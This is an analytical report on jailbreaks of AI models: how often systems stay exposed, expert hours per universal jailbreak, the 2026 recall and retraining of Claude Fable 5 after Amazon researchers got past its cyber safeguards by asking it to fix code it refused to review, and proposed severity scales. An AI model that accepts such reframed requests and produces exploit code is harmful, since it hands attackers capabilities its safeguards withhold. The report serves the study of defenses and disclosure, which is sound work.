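| New jailbreaks | One-day fixes | Three-day fixes | Fifteen-day fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
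| One every four months | 0.8% | 2.5% | 12% |
| One a month | 3.3% | 10% | 39% |
| Four a month | 12% | 33% | 86% |

Halving the time to a fix has the same effect as halving the number of jailbreaks, because only their product matters. A company can therefore make up for a weaker model by responding faster, up to a point. The time *t* includes the period before the company notices the jailbreak, which may be much longer than the repair. Reporting programs such as the one Anthropic set up for Fable 5 can shorten that period, but someone who plans to use a jailbreak has no reason to report it.

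If the time to a fix varies, the same formula holds with the average in place of *t*, so a few slow fixes can greatly increase exposure. For example, if a company fixes nine of ten jailbreaks in one day each and the last in 141 days, the average is 15 days and the system is exposed 39% of the time. A few jailbreaks that circulate privately could therefore matter more than dozens that people post online.

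The share of time exposed is also a better measure of the risk from some attackers than from others. In the three-day example, someone who tries the system on a random day has a 10% chance of finding it vulnerable. Someone who can use every new jailbreak as soon as it appears waits at most about a month on average, however quickly the company fixes each one. Faster fixes hinder that person only if the jailbreak stops working before their project is finished.

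For a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, *t* has no limit. If new jailbreaks appear at an average rate of one a month, the chance that at least one exists after a year is 1 − exp(−12), or more than 99.999%, and any such jailbreak will keep working on that copy.

The model leaves out clustering, although real jailbreaks probably arrive in groups because people copy and vary successful ideas. For the same average number of jailbreaks, clustering can reduce the share of time the system is exposed, because several jailbreaks work at once, but it can also make the periods of exposure worse. A fix may block a whole family of jailbreaks or only one wording. The formula also treats the rate *r* as constant, although it depends on how hard the system is to break and how many people are trying.

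### Expert time per universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute has the longest public record of how many expert hours it takes to find a universal jailbreak for leading models. Davies calls this metric "pretty rough", but it reflects effort, which the success rate of an old jailbreak can't. The table combines results from the institute's December 2025 trends report, OpenAI and the news site The Decoder.

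| System | Area tested | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models released six months apart, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two models | Biological misuse | more than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, released in April 2026 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, released in July 2026 | Cyber misuse | often within hours |

The roughly 40-fold rise in search time between the first two models is the clearest sign of progress. The UK AI Security Institute credits several companies' work on safety training, real-time monitoring, and finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. However, once the experts had found a jailbreak for the later model, it worked about as well as the earlier model's. The institute's jailbreaks generally got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so the defenses mainly made the search longer.

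Greater intelligence alone doesn't seem to explain the rise. Using data from a public attack competition, the institute found that scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The difference came mostly from how much companies invested in defense. Davies also reports differences between companies. His team took about 30 minutes to break some companies' latest models and about five hours to break others'. The average time for all models could therefore hide large differences.

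Defenses may have kept improving since 2025, despite the jailbreak times for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Those times are for cyber misuse, where dangerous and legitimate requests are harder to separate than in biology. Davies's team once needed only ten minutes to break a model on subjects other than biology, so six hours for a cyber jailbreak may be an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the model launched with the company's strongest safeguards yet.

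The jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours of work. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked, so the updates might only block the jailbreak's exact wording.

OpenAI and the institute went through several rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to launch, and some let the model complete long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. Later rounds should have become much harder if the early fixes had removed the underlying weakness, but the card doesn't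 give the hours for each round, so readers can't check whether this happened.

An equally skilled outsider would probably need more hours than these testers, who had access that outsiders lack. For GPT-5.6, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's exact policy wording, and could see the classifiers' decisions as they happened. In earlier work on biology, OpenAI also gave the institute models with some protections removed and turned off certain safeguards and account enforcement so that testers could study the parts separately. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than a skilled outsider.

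The institute is one team, while a popular model faces many attackers. If all attackers together spend *H* expert hours a month and each universal jailbreak takes *h* hours, the rate in the exposure model is *r* = *H*/*h*. If *H* is seven hours and *h* is ten minutes, 42 jailbreaks appear each month, and even if each takes three days to fix, the system is exposed more than 98% of the time. Raising *h* to seven hours reduces this to about 10%, but if the attackers then spend 70 hours a month, it rises to 63%. The extra hours could come from cheaper automated searches instead of more people.

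Whether the record is encouraging depends largely on the attacker. The cost of jailbreaking the best-defended systems has risen sharply. FAR.AI estimates far higher prices for the strongest models, which suggests that a casual attacker now has much less chance against some products. Four private testing firms with partial access to GPT-6 Astra's safeguards found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The institute argues that even imperfect safeguards can delay the cheap, widespread misuse of a dangerous ability after it appears, giving governments and companies time to prepare.

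Seven hours is only one working day for a well-funded group, though. The institute had already broken every system covered by its trends report, and it found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 too. OpenAI itself thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 described the model's cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. The company suspended access to the model that same month. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defenses improve, because his team has developed more sophisticated methods each time the companies made progress.

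## The recall and retraining of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 because of one reported jailbreak, the first time it had restricted a leading commercial AI model. Anthropic took the model offline for 19 days and trained a new safeguard classifier before restoring the model. The dispute was largely about how serious the jailbreak was, which the industry had no agreed way to measure.

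### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was open to the public and had classifiers that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security program. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give anyone abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

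Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes a person close to the company as saying the government approved the release.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their paper, describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual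 steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

Kahn points out in *‘Fix this code’* (2026) that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. That code may be one of the test scripts Moussouris mentions, since a common way to test a repair is to try the attack it should prevent.

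Amazon reported the jailbreak to Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

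At about 1 p.m. on June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

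US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreign national as an export, even if that person is in the United States. The letter therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, describes running a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute and stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

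### Narrow or universal

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the next day. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that a bypass that gives people access to a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials blamed the company's response and that the workaround unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details and that the company never refused to make a fix.

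Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow, because it got the model to find and repair flaws in code but didn't unlock the wide range of hacking tasks that a universal jailbreak would. It also argued that the jailbreak added nothing to what attackers already had. In the company's tests, weaker models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

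These arguments are separate, because even a narrow jailbreak can be dangerous if it unlocks something new. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. The government seems to have judged the jailbreak by what the model could do without its safeguards, while Anthropic judged it by the answers the jailbreak produced.

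The answers are better evidence of what the jailbreak had been shown to do. But Amazon's researchers used known or planted flaws, which weaker models could also find. The comparison with weaker models therefore can't show what would happen if someone gave Fable 5 code containing a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find. If the model repaired that flaw, the repair could reveal it. The jailbreak would still be narrow, but it would give an attacker information that weaker models couldn't provide.

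Moussouris rejected the word "bypass". She argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, so blocking these requests would make the model worse at defense. Anthropic had asked her to review the paper, and she said the company wasn't paying her.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter is good evidence that defenders use and value such models, but weaker evidence about this jailbreak, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the paper when they signed.

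The government may also have had other reasons to act. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos, though Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection, but CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the decision was based on objective security concerns. The directive is therefore poor evidence of how severe the government's experts thought the jailbreak was.

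### The new classifier

Anthropic's technical staff arrived in Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended without agreement. The company offered changes, but the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged them insufficient. Anthropic then made further fixes, according to an official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

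In a letter on June 26, the Commerce Department let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. The letter also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic says the new classifier stops over 99% of attempts that use Amazon's technique, and that the remaining attempts may yield some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both "extraordinarily strong".

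The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for reworded versions of that technique or for other ways of presenting the same task as a repair, both of which would be harder tests.

Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it published no rate, so nobody outside the company can tell what share of programmers the update affected. The company promised to reduce these mistakes over the following weeks.

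When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. A user whose request is wrongly blocked therefore usually gets a weaker answer rather than none. Moussouris still considers this a serious problem. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that few of the organizations most in need of help will ever qualify for Mythos, so they will have to do more of their security work with a weaker model. Attackers, meanwhile, can use foreign and open-weight models.

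The fallback also limits what the block can achieve. Opus 4.8 was among the models that could find the flaws described in Amazon's report and reproduce the exploit, so the user can still get the same result if Opus 4.8's safeguards allow the request. The new classifier mainly helps with flaws that Fable 5 can find but Opus 4.8 can't.

### How fast was the fix?

The controls lasted 18 days, a period that included political talks, government testing and at least one rejected set of changes. Anthropic did not say how long it spent training the classifier, so the retraining time is unknown. The case shows that a company can add protection against a specific jailbreak within weeks, get outside testers to check it and deploy it without releasing a new main model.

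Taking Fable 5 offline removed the usual time pressure on a developer, because nobody could use the jailbreak on the model while Anthropic worked on the fix. If the model had stayed online, 18 days would have been a long delay. In the exposure model from the previous section, a system with one new universal jailbreak a month and 18-day fixes is exposed about 45% of the time. But Anthropic said that Amazon's jailbreak was not universal. The recall also took the model away from all its legitimate users.

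Amazon's report also gave Anthropic a full description of the jailbreak, which made it unusually easy to fix. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in its tests that summer, but it did not compare the model with and without the new classifier, so the tests do not show whether the update helped.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic argued that developers and governments needed a common way to judge jailbreaks, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In July it published the draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

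Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- *Capability gain* measures how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if an expert has to pick out the few useful results from many bad ones.
- *Breadth* measures how many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
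- *Ease of weaponization* measures how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

If *g*, *b*, *w* and *d* are the four scores, the initial level is

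$$L=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } g=0\\ f(g+b+w+d) & \text{if } g>0\end{cases}$$

where *f* converts the total into a level. Assessors can raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough, if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or if it becomes worse in combination with other known jailbreaks.

A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, because no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same output gives an attacker nothing new and the jailbreak's rating drops to CJS-0.

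This rule has a drawback when several companies improve their models at about the same time. Each can point out that a jailbreak of its own model adds little to what the others offer. Attackers could then gain a great deal over a few years without any single jailbreak receiving a high score.

### Applying the criteria to Fable 5

The ratings in this table are rough estimates based on the published accounts, not official scores.

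| Criterion | Evidence | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker public models found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit | Zero |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several flaws, but in one kind of task | Low to medium |
| Ease of weaponization | The request was simple, but the researchers needed several manual steps | Medium |
| Discoverability | The request was ordinary, and the press had described it by June 15 | High |

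If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. If the technique had given users access to the full abilities of Mythos, as Fox Business reported, capability gain and breadth would both be high, and the jailbreak would probably rank near the top of the scale. Trying the same technique on flaws that other available models can't find could settle the dispute, which the scale alone doesn't do.

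The zero also depends on Anthropic's own comparison, and Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, so the rating supports the company's position but does not independently confirm it. If assessors gave capability gain a 1 instead, they would have to add the other three scores, so a small disagreement on the first criterion could greatly change the outcome.

Anthropic's July list of what its classifiers should block makes the exploit harder to dismiss. Anthropic counts repairing simple or known flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk. But it counts exploit development as high-risk and aims to block the automatic generation of exploits. So most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was in categories that Anthropic considers benign or low-risk, but the one exploit came close to something its classifiers are supposed to block.

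### Other scales and reporting

The Frontier Model Forum's November proposal grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Ferreira compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard way to rate ordinary software flaws. The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably score low on capability gain, low to medium on scope and medium on ease of deployment. Its overall grade would depend on whether scope and ease of deployment can outweigh a low capability gain. Under Anthropic's draft, they cannot outweigh a gain of zero.

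0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates a jailbreak as more severe if it breaks many models from many vendors, whereas Anthropic measures breadth by the number of tasks a jailbreak works on. Amazon's technique might also score low on 0DIN's measure, because Anthropic says other models found the flaws without any bypass, so those models had no safeguard to break.

Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

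The developer still decides how severe a reported jailbreak is. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, describes uneven results from reporting jailbreaks, even though he has personal contacts at many AI companies. Companies listen, but they dispute the severity of reports, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't guarantee action. A shared severity scale would give researchers a basis for challenging a low rating, but someone other than the developer would still need to hear the challenge.
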